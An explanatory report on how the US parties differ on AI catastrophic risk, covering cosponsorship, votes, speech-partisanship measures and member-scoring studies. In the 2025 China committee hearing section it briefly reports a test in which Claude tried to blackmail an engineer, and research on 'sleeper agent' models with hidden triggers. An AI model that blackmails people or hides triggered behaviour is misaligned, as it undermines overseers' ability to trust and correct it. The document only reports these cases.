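# Partisanship in Congress on AI risk: evidence from speech, cosponsorship and votes

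## What counts as a bipartisan position on AI risk

The United States Congress has two chambers, a House of Representatives with 435 voting members and a Senate with 100, and nearly every member is a Republican or a Democrat. Members of both parties have spent several years writing bills and making speeches about artificial intelligence (AI). Much of that work deals with harms that AI already causes or with the race against China, and some deals with the possibility that very capable AI could kill many people or escape human control. About two months before the November 2026 elections, lawmakers in both parties were putting forward proposals amid fears that developers might lose control of their most advanced models, as LaCasse reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026).

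Whether the parties agree about AI risk depends largely on what counts as agreement. In 2026 Anusha Mathur, of the Washington news outlet NOTUS, sorted members by whether their statements and bills were favourable to AI or critical of it, and concluded that views in Congress now mostly follow party lines. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a January 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, scored members on how seriously they take artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Its plots showed no obvious partisan split. These findings can both be right, because Mathur looked at views on AI as a whole, while the post covered only AGI, which few members ever mention.

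Republicans hold both chambers of the 119th Congress (2025 to 2026). The Senate has 53 Republicans, 45 Democrats and 2 independents who caucus with the Democrats. The Congressional Research Service's *Membership of the 119th Congress* (2025) gives those numbers for August 2025, and AAHKS's *119th Congress Leadership & Key Committee Reference* (2026), a directory from an association of surgeons, gives the same numbers a year later. The House numbers change more often, so any percentage of "House Republicans" needs a date. The House had 219 Republicans, 212 Democrats and 4 vacancies on 4 August 2025. A later, undated count in the House Press Gallery's *Party Breakdown* showed 218 Republicans, 214 Democrats, 1 independent and 2 vacancies. At least five members died or resigned between January and April 2026, based on the names the House Press Gallery listed.

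Dobson and Lollis (2026), in *Congressional Bipartisanship Scores by Member and Issue Area, 1983–2024*, count independents with the party they caucus with, so Senators Bernie Sanders and Angus King count as Democrats. Under that rule, the Senate has 53 Republicans and 47 Democrats. Most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, so a Republican bill usually needs at least seven votes from the Democratic side.

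### Three kinds of AI issue

A catastrophic-risk position is a stated view, or a bill, about AI causing mass casualties, escaping human control or ending humanity. One example is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. It would require companies that develop advanced AI to keep a working way to suspend or shut down their systems, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*.

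Present-harm issues concern damage that AI already does, such as sexual deepfakes, chatbots that endanger children, discrimination and fraud. Congress has legislated in this area with the Take It Down Act, which bars publishing intimate images, including AI-generated ones, without the subject's consent. It passed by a vote of 409 to 2.

Competitiveness issues concern keeping American AI ahead, chiefly of China, through chip export controls, investment or light regulation. Representative Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, summed up this attitude in a statement to NOTUS: "It is an economic competitiveness issue, a national security issue, and a China issue."

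Many positions fit more than one of these categories. Suppose a bill required AI developers to test whether their models help people make biological weapons. An engineered pandemic would cause mass casualties, so support for the bill counts as a catastrophic-risk position. But a member could vote for it on ordinary national-security grounds, as they might vote for money to stop terrorists getting nerve gas, without believing that AI will ever act on its own. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, has said that "bad guys can use artificial intelligence to create new pandemics". Whether he counts as a Republican worried about catastrophic risk depends on whether a researcher classifies that remark as being about catastrophe or security. Under the definition above he does count, because mass casualties are enough. It is still worth recording separately whether a member fears people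 misusing AI or AI acting on its own, because members who agree about the first may not agree about the second.

One hearing can also cover both competitiveness and catastrophic risk. In 2025 the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a session called "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead", which suggests a focus on competitiveness alone. The LessWrong post *Congress Asks Better Questions* reports that the committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, opened with a clip from *The Matrix* and a warning about a "rogue AI army". Moran, a Republican, asked about strategic surprise from AI research done by AI. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports that Krishnamoorthi insisted that no AI, American or Chinese, should be released until people know it is safe. A study that sorts hearings by title would put the whole session under China and miss some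 of the plainest talk of catastrophe in Congress, which sorting sentence by sentence would find.

Votes on preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws, are the hardest to interpret. A moratorium on state AI laws is one form of preemption. State AI laws cover deepfakes, children's chatbots and, in some cases, the safety of the most advanced models. Supporters of overriding them often argue that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies in competition with China. A vote on preemption therefore involves all three kinds of issue, and a senator can also vote no because they want states to govern themselves. It is hard to tell which of these reasons explains the Senate's 99–1 rejection of a ten-year moratorium in July 2025. Bundling preemption with other measures makes votes even harder to interpret. NOTUS describes a 2026 House bill, from one Republican and one Democrat, that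 combines national safety guidelines for AI with a ban on state regulation of AI developers. Members might vote for or against that bill because of the ban, whatever they think of the guidelines.

### How Congress records what members do

The *Congressional Record* publishes speeches from the floor of both chambers. *Using the Congressional Record*, a House guide, describes it as a "substantially verbatim" account, in which members may fix grammar and typing errors. According to *About the Congressional Record*, the *Record* also has a section called Extensions of Remarks, where House members publish statements they never delivered on the floor. Counts of AI mentions in the *Record* therefore include some undelivered statements.

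Committee hearings, where members question witnesses, have their own transcripts, which can come out months later. Committees also hold markups, where they vote on whether to amend a bill and send it to the full chamber. When a committee takes a roll call, it publishes how each member voted. These votes are good evidence about the committee but weaker evidence about the full chamber, because members tend to seek seats on committees whose subjects they already care about.

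Bills leave a record of support before anyone votes. Each House bill has one sponsor, who introduces it, and any number of cosponsors, who formally add their names. Those who sign by the day of introduction are "original" cosponsors, and members can join or withdraw until the committees have finished with the bill. The Congressional Research Service's *Sponsorship and Cosponsorship of House Bills* (2025) notes that cosponsors are generally understood to support the measure. A missing name is much harder to interpret, because the member may dislike the bill, may be waiting to see who else joins, or may never have looked at the "Dear Colleague" letter that the sponsor sent to other offices to gather support.

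House votes often don't record how each member voted. The Congressional Research Service's *House Voting Procedures* describes four voting methods. In a voice vote, members call out "aye" or "no" together, and in a division, they stand while the chair counts them. Only the other two, the yea-and-nay vote and the recorded vote, show how each member voted. To get a recorded vote, a member needs the support of one-fifth of a quorum, which is 44 people in a full House. Outside the rulebook, people call both yea-and-nay and recorded votes "recorded votes" or "roll calls".

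Eleven senators can force a roll call, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Voting and Quorum Procedures in the Senate* (2020). Otherwise, the Senate votes by voice, or the presiding officer announces that "without objection" the matter is agreed to. The Senate settles most questions by voice vote, according to the manual of Senate procedure published by the GPO, the government's printer. A voice vote is as binding as any other, but it creates no public record of how each senator voted, according to guidance from the Secretary of the Senate.

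Roll calls are a skewed sample of what Congress decides, because they happen only when enough members want each vote recorded by name, perhaps to embarrass opponents or to claim credit for a popular bill. A measure that passes by unanimous consent, meaning that nobody objected, might have the enthusiastic support of all 100 senators, or it might equally have the support of 20 and no objection from the other 80.

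### Four meanings of "bipartisan"

People who call a position bipartisan may mean that at least one member of each party holds it, that the two parties hold it at the same rate, that a member's place on the left–right scale does not predict whether they hold it, or that most members of both parties hold it. A position can meet one of these definitions without meeting the others.

Press offices usually call a bill bipartisan if at least one member from each party backs it. In September 2026 Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, announced the Stop Rogue AI Act with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and his press release called it a bipartisan bill. The bill met that standard, but the support of two members doesn't show where the other 533 members of Congress stand.

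Dobson and Lollis measure the same idea by degree. For each bill, they calculate the share of original cosponsors who come from the party opposite the sponsor's, then average those shares over the sponsor's bills in that Congress. A Democrat might sponsor two bills, one with four original cosponsors, including one Republican (0.25), and one with two, both Republicans (1.0). The Democrat's score would be 0.625. Because a high score can be based on as little evidence as this, Dobson and Lollis also offer a version that pulls scores towards the chamber's mean. The member's own score gets a weight of *n*/(*n* + 10), where *n* is the number of bills, and the mean gets the rest. If the chamber's mean were 0.30, this Democrat's own score would get a weight of one-sixth and the adjusted score would be about 0.35. The adjustment matters for AI because most members have sponsored few AI bills or none.

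Their data also show that some subjects attract more cross-party support than others. Between 1983 and 2024, international affairs had consistently higher scores and education had lower ones. A bill about competing with China may therefore start with an advantage unrelated to AI. AI is not one of the dataset's 34 policy areas, so it has no score of its own. The Lugar Center, which publishes an index of bipartisanship, points out that members of the minority are more likely to cosponsor the other party's bills, because the majority proposes more of the legislation and chairs the committees. This is a reason to expect more Democratic cosponsors on Republican AI bills than the reverse in the 119th Congress, even if the two parties cared equally.

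The party gap compares the two parties' rates of support for a position by subtracting the share of one party that takes it from the share of the other that does. For example, a chamber might have 50 Democrats and 50 Republicans, some of whom have said they are concerned about catastrophic AI risk.

| Concerned Democrats | Concerned Republicans | Party gap | Share of whole chamber | Majority of both parties? |
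|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 50 (8%) | 4 of 50 (8%) | 0 points | 8% | No |
| 45 of 50 (90%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 30 points | 75% | Yes |
| 4 of 50 (8%) | 1 of 50 (2%) | 6 points | 5% | No |

In a 100-member chamber split evenly between two parties, if four members of each party have expressed concern about AI risk, the party gap is zero, but eight votes will not pass a bill. If 45 members of one party and 30 of the other have expressed concern, the gap is 30 percentage points, which would look like polarisation in a headline. Yet those 75 members include most of each party, and a bill they all backed would pass easily. Someone who wants legislation should strongly prefer the second case, despite its larger party gap.

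The last row shows a different problem, which is that a small gap in percentage points can be a large relative difference. The parties are six points apart, but a Democrat in that chamber is four times as likely as a Republican to be concerned. When few members hold a position, the gap has to be small, regardless of how the parties view it. A small gap is therefore informative only alongside the number of members who hold the position.

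### Silence and disagreement

Salience is how much attention members give an issue, not which side they take. The distinction matters for catastrophic AI risk because many members have said nothing about it. *What Washington Says About AGI* found no substantial quotations on any AI topic for 151 members and left them out of its plots. NOTUS found enough material to classify 256 members, fewer than half of Congress.

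How a researcher counts silent members can decide the result. Suppose that in the invented chamber ten Democrats have spoken about catastrophic risk, eight of them with concern, and five Republicans have spoken, four with concern. Among those who have spoken, 80 per cent in each party have expressed concern. Among all members, the figures are 16 per cent of Democrats and 8 per cent of Republicans, so Democrats are twice as likely to have expressed concern. Both calculations are correct, but the first describes how the parties divide once members take up the subject, while the second also reflects how many have taken it up. The lower Republican figure in the second does not show greater opposition, since a party that has not yet thought about an issue may still go either way on it.

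### Ideology scores

Testing whether concern about AI risk follows ideology requires a numerical measure of each member's ideology. The political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal developed the best-known measure, DW-NOMINATE, in the 1980s, and the website Voteview publishes the scores. The procedure places members on a map so that the distance between two of them reflects how differently they have voted. It uses only roll-call votes, not information about what the bills contained. Voteview's *About the project* explains that the map's main dimension has run from liberal to conservative through most of American history. A near-unanimous vote adds almost nothing to the map because it barely separates members.

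GovTrack, a website that tracks legislation, bases its ideology scores on cosponsorship, placing members closer together the more their sponsored and cosponsored bills overlap. According to GovTrack's *2019 Report Cards* (2020), the scores come without a margin of error and fluctuate a good deal. GovTrack gives no ideology score to members who introduced fewer than ten bills or who have a low "leadership" score. The leadership score is based on how often colleagues cosponsor a member's bills, according to Ballotpedia's *GovTrack's Political Spectrum & Legislative Leadership ranking*.

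Using GovTrack's score to explain who cosponsors AI bills is partly circular, because the score is calculated from cosponsorships. Any single AI bill barely changes a member's score, since Dobson and Lollis's dataset works out at about 7,000 cosponsored bills per Congress. The larger problem is that members who often sign the other party's bills are placed near the middle of the scale because they do so. Finding that "moderates" sign cross-party AI bills therefore comes close to restating how GovTrack defines a moderate. DW-NOMINATE, which is calculated from roll-call votes, avoids this problem when explaining cosponsorship but has it when explaining votes. Neither score has the problem when explaining speech, which is how *What Washington Says About AGI* used GovTrack's scores.

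Ideology can also reveal splits that the party gap hides. The 100 invented members can be ranked from 1, the furthest left, to 100, the furthest right, with Democrats in the first 50 places. If the concerned members are the 20 most left-wing in each party (the progressive Democrats and the moderate Republicans), 40 per cent of each party is concerned and the gap is zero, but the correlation between rank and concern is about −0.42, a clear tilt to the left. If they are instead the 20 furthest left and the 20 furthest right in the chamber, the gap and the correlation are both zero, even though every member at the two ends is concerned and nobody in the middle is. *What Washington Says About AGI* noted a faint hint of that U shape in its plot of concern about existential risk, but rightly did not rely on it because the sample had so few members.

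## What members say on the floor and in hearings

Congress has voted on AI only a few times, but its members have talked about it for years in floor speeches and especially in committee hearings. Members who fear that AI will escape human control can say so long before a bill on the subject comes to a vote. Researchers can use text analysis to compare the parties across thousands of speeches, but this method works best on common words, and the words that mark a catastrophic-risk position are rare.

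### From words to numbers

The simplest method is a keyword count. A researcher picks words such as "superintelligence" or "extinction", counts how often each party's members use them, and divides by how much each party speaks. Anyone can check the result, but it measures only which subjects members raise, not what they think about them. Bernie Sanders, in a long Senate speech on AI on 25 February 2026, brought up China to argue that the United States should not be racing it to build a dangerous technology (Congressional Record, 2026). A keyword count would group that remark with speeches by members who want to win the race.

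Keyword searches can return many irrelevant sentences. Hiray, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *CoCoHD*, assembled records of 32,697 congressional hearings and used some of them to study attitudes to fossil fuels. They started with four words ("fossil", "fuel", "renewable" and "energy"), used software to expand the list to about 100 related words, and kept every sentence that contained at least one. This reduced more than two million sentences from one House committee to about 160,000. The team read 1,000 of those and found that 291 had nothing to do with energy policy, 393 were neutral, and only 316 leaned towards or away from fossil fuels. AI keywords may be more or less accurate than energy keywords, but raw counts of them call for the same caution.

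Topic models don't require researchers to choose keywords in advance. The software finds groups of words that tend to appear in the same documents, and the researcher labels each group. For example, a researcher might label a group containing "chips", "export" and "Huawei" as "China". The model also estimates how much of each party's speech belongs to each group. This works well for subjects that members discuss at length, but the model will probably assign a few sentences about losing control of AI to the larger topic around them.

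A third method is to train a classifier, a program that predicts a speaker's party, on speeches by members whose party is known, and then test it on other speakers. If it does no better than chance, the parties talk alike. *C-QUERI* (Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar, 2025) applied this method to the questions that members put to witnesses in 16,130 committee hearings. Hearings suit the comparison because the rules give members equal time and alternate between the parties. The classifier predicted the questioner's party correctly 59 per cent of the time, 8 percentage points better than always choosing the party that asked more questions. Accuracy ranged from close to chance in some settings to more than 70 per cent in others.

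Rudra and colleagues used transcripts available in April 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT, so their data contain almost nothing of the current debate about AI. The data are still a useful benchmark. A typical question in an ordinary hearing shows only slight signs of the member's party, so it is less remarkable than it may sound when Republicans and Democrats ask similar questions about AI.

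### Guessing a party from one phrase

Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2016), in *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, turned the guessing game into an exact measure of partisanship. They imagine an observer who knows how often each party uses each phrase but starts with no idea which party a speaker belongs to. Partisanship is the probability that the observer would expect to assign to the speaker's true party after hearing one phrase.

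Let q(R) be the share of Republicans' phrases that a given phrase makes up, and q(D) the same share for Democrats. After hearing the phrase, the observer puts the probability that the speaker is a Republican at

ρ = q(R) / (q(R) + q(D)).

The measure averages this over all phrases and both parties:

π = ½ Σ q(R)ρ + ½ Σ q(D)(1 − ρ).

The measure equals 0.5 when the parties talk identically, so an observer can guess a speaker's party no better than chance, and 1 when they have no phrases in common.

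Suppose members say only three things about AI. Republicans say "China" 70 per cent of the time, "bias" 20 per cent and "extinction" 10 per cent. Democrats say "China" 40 per cent of the time, "bias" 50 per cent and "extinction" 10 per cent.

| Phrase | q(R) | q(D) | ρ | Amount added to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "China" | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.636 | 0.020 |
| "bias" | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.286 | 0.032 |
| "extinction" | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.500 | 0 |

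The Republican half of the formula is ½ × (0.70 × 0.636 + 0.20 × 0.286 + 0.10 × 0.5), or about 0.276. The Democratic half is the same, and π is about 0.553. The last column shows what each phrase contributes, using the formula rearranged as π = ½ + ¼ Σ (q(R) − q(D))² / (q(R) + q(D)). "Extinction" contributes nothing because both parties say it equally often, so the observer learns nothing about party from hearing it.

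The rearranged formula also shows that a subject raised by only one party can leave π almost unchanged if members seldom mention it. Suppose instead that Republicans never used the word "extinction", while it made up 1 per cent of what Democrats said. Every member who used the word would be a Democrat, yet it would add only 0.0025 to π. For AI risk, the value of ρ for the particular phrase therefore matters more than π for the whole vocabulary.

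With a π of 0.553, an observer who hears one phrase can guess the speaker's party only slightly better than chance, but evidence accumulates as the speaker goes on. If each phrase is an independent choice, an observer who hears "China" three times from one speaker in the invented Congress should be 84 per cent confident that the speaker is a Republican. For real speeches, Gentzkow and colleagues report the probability of guessing a speaker's party correctly from a one-minute speech. It was 54 per cent in 1873–75 and still only 57 per cent in 1989–90, then rose steeply after the 1994 election and reached 73 per cent in 2007–09.

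Most of the rise came from the parties using different words for the same topic, such as "estate tax" and "death tax", and less came from their choosing different topics. Differences in speech are therefore an imperfect measure of differences in position. Members of opposite parties may want the same law on children's chatbots but describe it differently. They may also use the same words to disagree, as they would if one warned of an "existential threat" from AI and another called the existential threat a fairy tale. Party differences in speech have also not tracked those in voting. Differences in roll-call votes fell from the late nineteenth century to the middle of the twentieth and then rose, while differences in speech stayed low and roughly flat until the 1990s.

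### Why rare phrases mislead

Researchers can only estimate q(R) and q(D) from the phrases that members happened to say, and chance strongly affects the estimates for rare phrases.

Suppose two members each say "loss of control" once in a session, and that the phrase has no connection with party, so each speaker is equally likely to be a Republican or a Democrat. Half the time, both will come from the same party, and the obvious calculation will treat the phrase as a perfect sign of that party and give it a value of 1. The other half of the time, they will come from different parties, and the value will be 0.5. The average is 0.75, but the right answer is 0.5. If the parties speak equally often, the calculation gives such a phrase an average value of ½ + 1/(2*n*) when it has *n* independent uses, which is 0.625 for four uses and 0.505 for a hundred. A vocabulary of phrases that each occur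 four times would look more partisan than the invented Congress above, even if party made no difference to what anyone said.

The problem is worse in real speeches because members repeat themselves. Ten uses of "loss of control" in one senator's speech are hardly better evidence about the parties than one.

Gentzkow and colleagues tested how much the bias matters by shuffling the party labels at random. Shuffling removes any connection between party and speech, so the correct answer is 0.5, but the obvious calculation gave a number far above that. Without a correction, they would have concluded that speech was much more partisan in the distant past than it is now. A significant bias remained when they dropped rare phrases, even after they had dropped 99 per cent of all phrases.

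One correction excludes each speaker's own speech when estimating which party that speaker's phrases indicate. If two people use "loss of control", each one's party is guessed from the other's. Both guesses are right if they share a party, giving a value of 1, and wrong if they don't, giving 0. The average is now 0.5, as it should be. The correction has to ignore any phrase that only one person used.

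Their preferred method goes further and assumes that a phrase has no connection with party unless the evidence for one is strong enough. It also adjusts for the speaker's state, region, gender and chamber, and for whether the speaker's party is in the majority. The assumption suits measuring a century and a half of speech, but it can miss real differences on a new and rare subject. If Democrats mentioned loss of control twice as often as Republicans, but the phrase came up only a dozen times a year, the method might well find no difference, so a null result for a rare phrase is weak evidence that the parties agree.

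Some of the talk would not enter the calculation. Gentzkow and colleagues keep only phrases that members have spoken at least 100 times across all sessions, with further minimums for single sessions and for the number of speakers. They also leave out Extensions of Remarks and anyone who is neither a Republican nor a Democrat, so they would not count speech on AI by Sanders, an independent.

### Counts of talk about AI

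The most direct comparison of how the two parties talk about AI comes from Chamber of Progress, which ran a topic model on testimony from 28 hearings in 2023 (*Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers*, 2023). Republicans were far more likely to raise China and American competitiveness, while Democrats were more likely to raise discrimination, misinformation and labour. The group also found that lawmakers began the year with deepfake audio clips and talk of a new federal agency, and ended it looking at specific harms and remedies.

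The announcement gives no percentages for these differences, so "far more likely" could describe a wide range of gaps. Chamber of Progress is a centre-left technology industry coalition. It says its corporate partners have no vote or veto over its positions, but technology companies have an interest in Congress losing enthusiasm for a new AI regulator, so the finding that this has happened is worth checking independently. Loss of control and mass casualties appear on neither party's list, perhaps because the parties raised them equally or because hardly anyone raised them. The announcement doesn't show which.

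The part about China fits later evidence. NOTUS found in 2026 that many Republicans wanted American AI to keep pace with China, and it quoted several who also wanted light regulation. But mentioning China does not mark a speaker as Republican the way "death tax" does, because Democrats raise it too. C4ISRNET's *Democrats and Republicans see role for government in development of AI* (2023) describes a hearing at which Stephen Lynch, a Massachusetts Democrat, wondered whether respect for individual rights might let China get "very far ahead of us". At the same hearing, William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, worried that heavy regulation would drive businesses abroad. Both men were talking about competitiveness, but only Timmons clearly argued against regulation.

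*Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) is a much larger study that includes Congress, but its subject is how parties talk about AI and work. It draws on about 1.5 million speeches made in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. A search for AI-related terms in many languages found 19,411 speeches. A language model, which was not given the speaker's party family, then picked out the 5,317 that concerned work and labelled each as treating AI as a threat, an opportunity or both. On 538 speeches that a person had also read, the model's judgement of relevance matched the person's 97.8 per cent of the time.

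Speeches from the United States described AI as an opportunity for work much more often than as a threat, as did those from Canada, Taiwan and Germany. The study mainly compares families of parties across countries, rather than Republicans with Democrats. Conservative, liberal, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties described AI as an opportunity in roughly 80 to 86 per cent of the speeches that took a clear view. Social democrats described it as a threat and as an opportunity about equally often, and around nine in ten radical-left speeches described it as a threat.

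If Republicans resemble conservatives elsewhere, they should sound more optimistic than Democrats about jobs. Chueri and Törnberg also found that governing parties were more optimistic than opposition parties, after allowing for ideology. Some of the Republicans' current optimism may therefore come from being in power, and could fade when they lose it. These findings are limited evidence of how members view catastrophic risk, because a speech can count as pessimistic about work without mentioning any danger to human life. The American data also come only from the House floor and exclude committee hearings and the Senate.

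A count, by party, of how often members say "AGI", "superintelligence" or "extinction" in the *Congressional Record* would settle the question of salience, but such a count is hard to find and may not exist yet. If few members use these words, one long speech by Sanders, an independent, could determine which party appears to care more, so anyone making the count would have to decide how to treat it. In that speech, given in February, he said that superintelligent AI could become independent of human control and threaten the human race, and that he was "deeply concerned about the existential threat posed by AI". But most of the speech was about jobs, billionaires, children's mental health and data centres' electricity use. He also introduced superintelligence as something that "very knowledgeable people fear", and a strict coder might not count that sentence as his own opinion.

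### The China committee's 2025 hearing, member by member

When phrases are too rare to count, reading what members said is more useful. The House China committee's 2025 hearing is well suited to this because 14 identifiable members, seven from each party, asked about AI one after another. The table sorts their contributions by whether they concerned AI escaping human control or causing mass casualties. It draws on Transformer and on *Congress Asks Better Questions*, which is based on the video of the hearing.

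| Member | Main points raised | Catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Krishnamoorthi (D) | A "rogue AI army"; unsafe releases; Chinese models; chip smuggling | Yes |
| Tokuda (D) | Whether any country, including the US, could lose control of superintelligence | Yes |
| Moulton (D) | An international agreement to limit extreme uses of AI by adversaries | Unclear |
| Khanna (D) | Whether outsiders should have to verify safety tests | Unclear |
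| Torres (D) | Superintelligence as the route to becoming the leading superpower | No |
| Carson (D) | Information warfare | No |
| Brown (D) | Workers whom automation might leave behind | No |
| Dunn (R) | A model that attempted blackmail in a test; models with hidden behaviour | Yes |
| Moran (R) | AI that carries out its own research; "red lines" for China | Yes |
| Johnson (R) | How frightening the testimony was; safety against speed | Unclear |
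| Nunn (R) | AI-accelerated cyberattacks; the Chinese company Zhipu | No |
| Moolenaar (R) | Chip smuggling; recruiting foreign talent | No |
| LaHood (R) | A patchwork of state AI laws | No |
| Hinson (R) | Chinese theft of technology; the political ties of Anthropic's staff | No |

Two members of each party clearly raised catastrophic risk, so there is no party gap on the strict count. Including unclear cases raises the count to four Democrats and three Republicans, a difference of one person, or 14 percentage points. Some of the labels are debatable. Neal Dunn of Florida asked about an experiment in which Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, tried to blackmail an engineer, and about research on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until something triggers them. He asked questions rather than stating a position, but when Jack Clark of Anthropic tried to reassure him,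 Dunn answered, "I'm not sure I feel a lot better".

The parties differed more over what to do. Raja Krishnamoorthi was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to comply with the laws that apply to people. Seth Moulton wanted something like the Geneva Conventions for AI, and Ro Khanna asked whether third-party verification should be required. None of the three Republicans who came closest to these fears proposed a comparable restriction on American developers. Dusty Johnson of South Dakota said that the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues, but he also asked whether attention to safety would slow the country down. Moran's question was about China. He asked which line the Chinese must not be allowed to cross, and a witness, Mark Beall, raised a concern about loss of control by answering that it was AI that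 automates AI research.

Transformer reported that the committee's leaders, Krishnamoorthi and the Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, jointly introduced the No Adversarial AI Act, which would keep the federal government from using Chinese AI models such as DeepSeek. That bill dealt with competition and security, while the AGI Safety Act was Krishnamoorthi's own project.

The witnesses influenced what members discussed at this hearing, so it isn't a neutral test of what members think about unprompted. Beall's opening statement described two races, an ordinary contest with China and a race to superintelligence that everyone might lose. When Jill Tokuda of Hawaii called superintelligence one of the largest existential threats, she attributed the point to his testimony. Clark had raised the blackmail experiment before Dunn asked about it. Members of both parties chose to take up the alarming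 parts of the testimony, but with different witnesses they might have spent the whole session on chips.

### The April 2026 roundtable

Beall spoke again on 16 April 2026, at a House Oversight subcommittee roundtable called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". Newsday reported what four Republicans and four Democrats said there. This time the only direct question about catastrophe came from a Republican, Eli Crane of Arizona, who asked the panel whether, in the AI race, "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, replied that he did not think AI would kill us, though he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously. A keyword search for "kill us" would return Atkinson's reply but not Crane's question.

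The other Republicans had little in common with Crane or with one another. Eric Burlison of Missouri praised the industry, compared a factory's use of AI to *Star Trek*, and asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms. Timmons, who had warned about overregulation in 2023, asked whether it should be illegal for AI to use someone's likeness in pornographic images. John McGuire of Virginia worried that an AI system might, on moral grounds, stop American forces from using lethal force. His worry is hard to classify because a machine that disobeys sounds like loss of control, but the outcome he wanted to avoid was American forces failing to use lethal force.

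Among the Democrats, James Walkinshaw of Virginia asked about federal workers who put sensitive data into chatbots. Yassamin Ansari of Arizona raised AI's use in the war with Iran, its energy use and its effects on the climate. Dave Min of California feared "a revolution on our hands" if Congress did not deal with the effects people would soon feel. Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, hoped AI would cure diseases but doubted that Congress would put guardrails in place before "the house is on fire". Min and Frost were alarmed, but neither described AI killing large numbers of people or escaping control, so under a strict reading neither took a catastrophic-risk position.

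By that reading, the count at the roundtable was one of four Republicans and none of four Democrats, so a word such as "destruction" would look like a sign of a Republican speaker. Sanders's speech seven weeks earlier would make "existential threat" look like a sign of a Democrat, if he is counted with the party he caucuses with. Both would be weak conclusions because of the bias Gentzkow and colleagues describe, in which a rare phrase seems typical of whichever party happened to use it.

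News coverage also distorts what members say. The headline of *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a copy of the same news story on Rep. Dave Min's House website, refers to fears of "destruction", a word from Crane's question. Most of the members the story quotes were worried about other things, including the hacking abilities of Mythos, a model that Anthropic had recently announced and was offering only to selected customers.

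### Who sets the subject and who writes the speech

Committee chairs choose the topics of hearings, which affects any count of what members say. A witness from the R Street Institute, a think tank, testified at three House hearings on AI within three months in 2025. One was about competition with China, one about federal and state regulation, and one about the government's own use of AI. The results of a topic model run on those hearings would show plenty of talk about China and state laws, whatever members privately worried about most. Republicans have chaired every House committee since 2023, so a finding that members raise China more often may partly reflect Republican chairs' decisions to schedule hearings about China.

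The witnesses matter too, as Beall's and Clark's testimony showed. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied the "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, and found that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Members of both parties were therefore hearing about AI from much the same kind of source, which may partly explain why they sounded alike. The industry's presence doesn't bias the discussion in one obvious direction, since some people in the industry warn about catastrophe and others dismiss it.

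The China committee hearing and the April roundtable together give the views of 22 members, about 4 per cent of Congress. Both events attracted attention because of striking remarks, so they are a poor sample for estimating how often members make such remarks. A fuller sample takes time to collect because some hearing transcripts take years to come out. Hiray and colleagues could find no transcripts from the House Energy and Commerce Committee for 2021 and 2022. Researchers who want to follow the fast-moving debate of 2026 have to rely on video, news reports and whatever members choose to publish.

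Members' words may also not be their own. Staff have always written speeches, and AI now seems to write some of them too. In *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Decker ran the *Congressional Record* from January 2023 onwards through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. Pangram classified about 3 per cent of floor speeches and 26 per cent of Extensions of Remarks as largely AI-written. Decker then had Claude score the ideology of each text. Within both parties, AI-written text was more socially progressive than the member's own ideology would predict, by about 30 per cent of the gap between the parties.

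For floor speeches, the effect on a party average should be tiny. If 3 per cent of speeches each moved by 30 per cent of the gap, the average would shift by about 1 per cent of the gap. For Extensions of Remarks, the same calculation gives about 8 per cent. That is enough to matter in a close comparison and is a good reason to leave them out, as Gentzkow and colleagues do. Decker suspects the cause is partly the default writing style of the AI companies' models and partly the kind of document that offices give to AI, often a tribute or a congratulation. The work is a preliminary analysis on a blog and depends on the detector being right. Decker has already withdrawn one result, about staff who carry the habit from office to office, after finding an error.

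AI drafting could also make the parties sound more alike than they are. Suppose both parties' offices took 26 per cent of their phrases from the same chatbot, whose phrasing fell exactly midway between theirs. The differences between q(R) and q(D) would shrink by 26 per cent, and because the formula squares those differences, the part of π above 0.5 would shrink by about 45 per cent. In the invented Congress, π would fall from 0.553 to 0.529 without any member changing their mind. At the 3 per cent that Decker found on the floor, the shrinkage would be only about 6 per cent, so floor speeches are fairly safe to use.

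## Studies that score each member's public statements

Counting words works badly when the words are rare, as terms for AI catastrophe are. Researchers can instead gather what each member has said about AI and judge where that member stands. Zephaniah Roe and Anusha Mathur each tried to do this for all of Congress in the first half of 2026. Roe used language models, and Mathur used public statements, bills and correspondence with members' offices.

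### Scoring Congress with two language models

For *What Washington Says About AGI*, a post published on 16 January 2026, Roe had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 search the web for each sitting member's public statements on AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored each member on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about existential risk (a danger to humanity as a whole) and how far competition with China drove their views. Roe plotted these scores against GovTrack's ideology scores. AI wrote much of the code, which costs about $300 to run in full.

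A reader asked how far the scores could be trusted, and Roe explained one precaution in the comments on *What Washington Says About AGI*. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text and then picks one according to those probabilities, so the same member could get different scores on different runs. Roe instead averaged the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. If GPT-4o gave a 60 per cent probability to a score of 90 and a 40 per cent probability to a score of 30, the member would get 66 every time.

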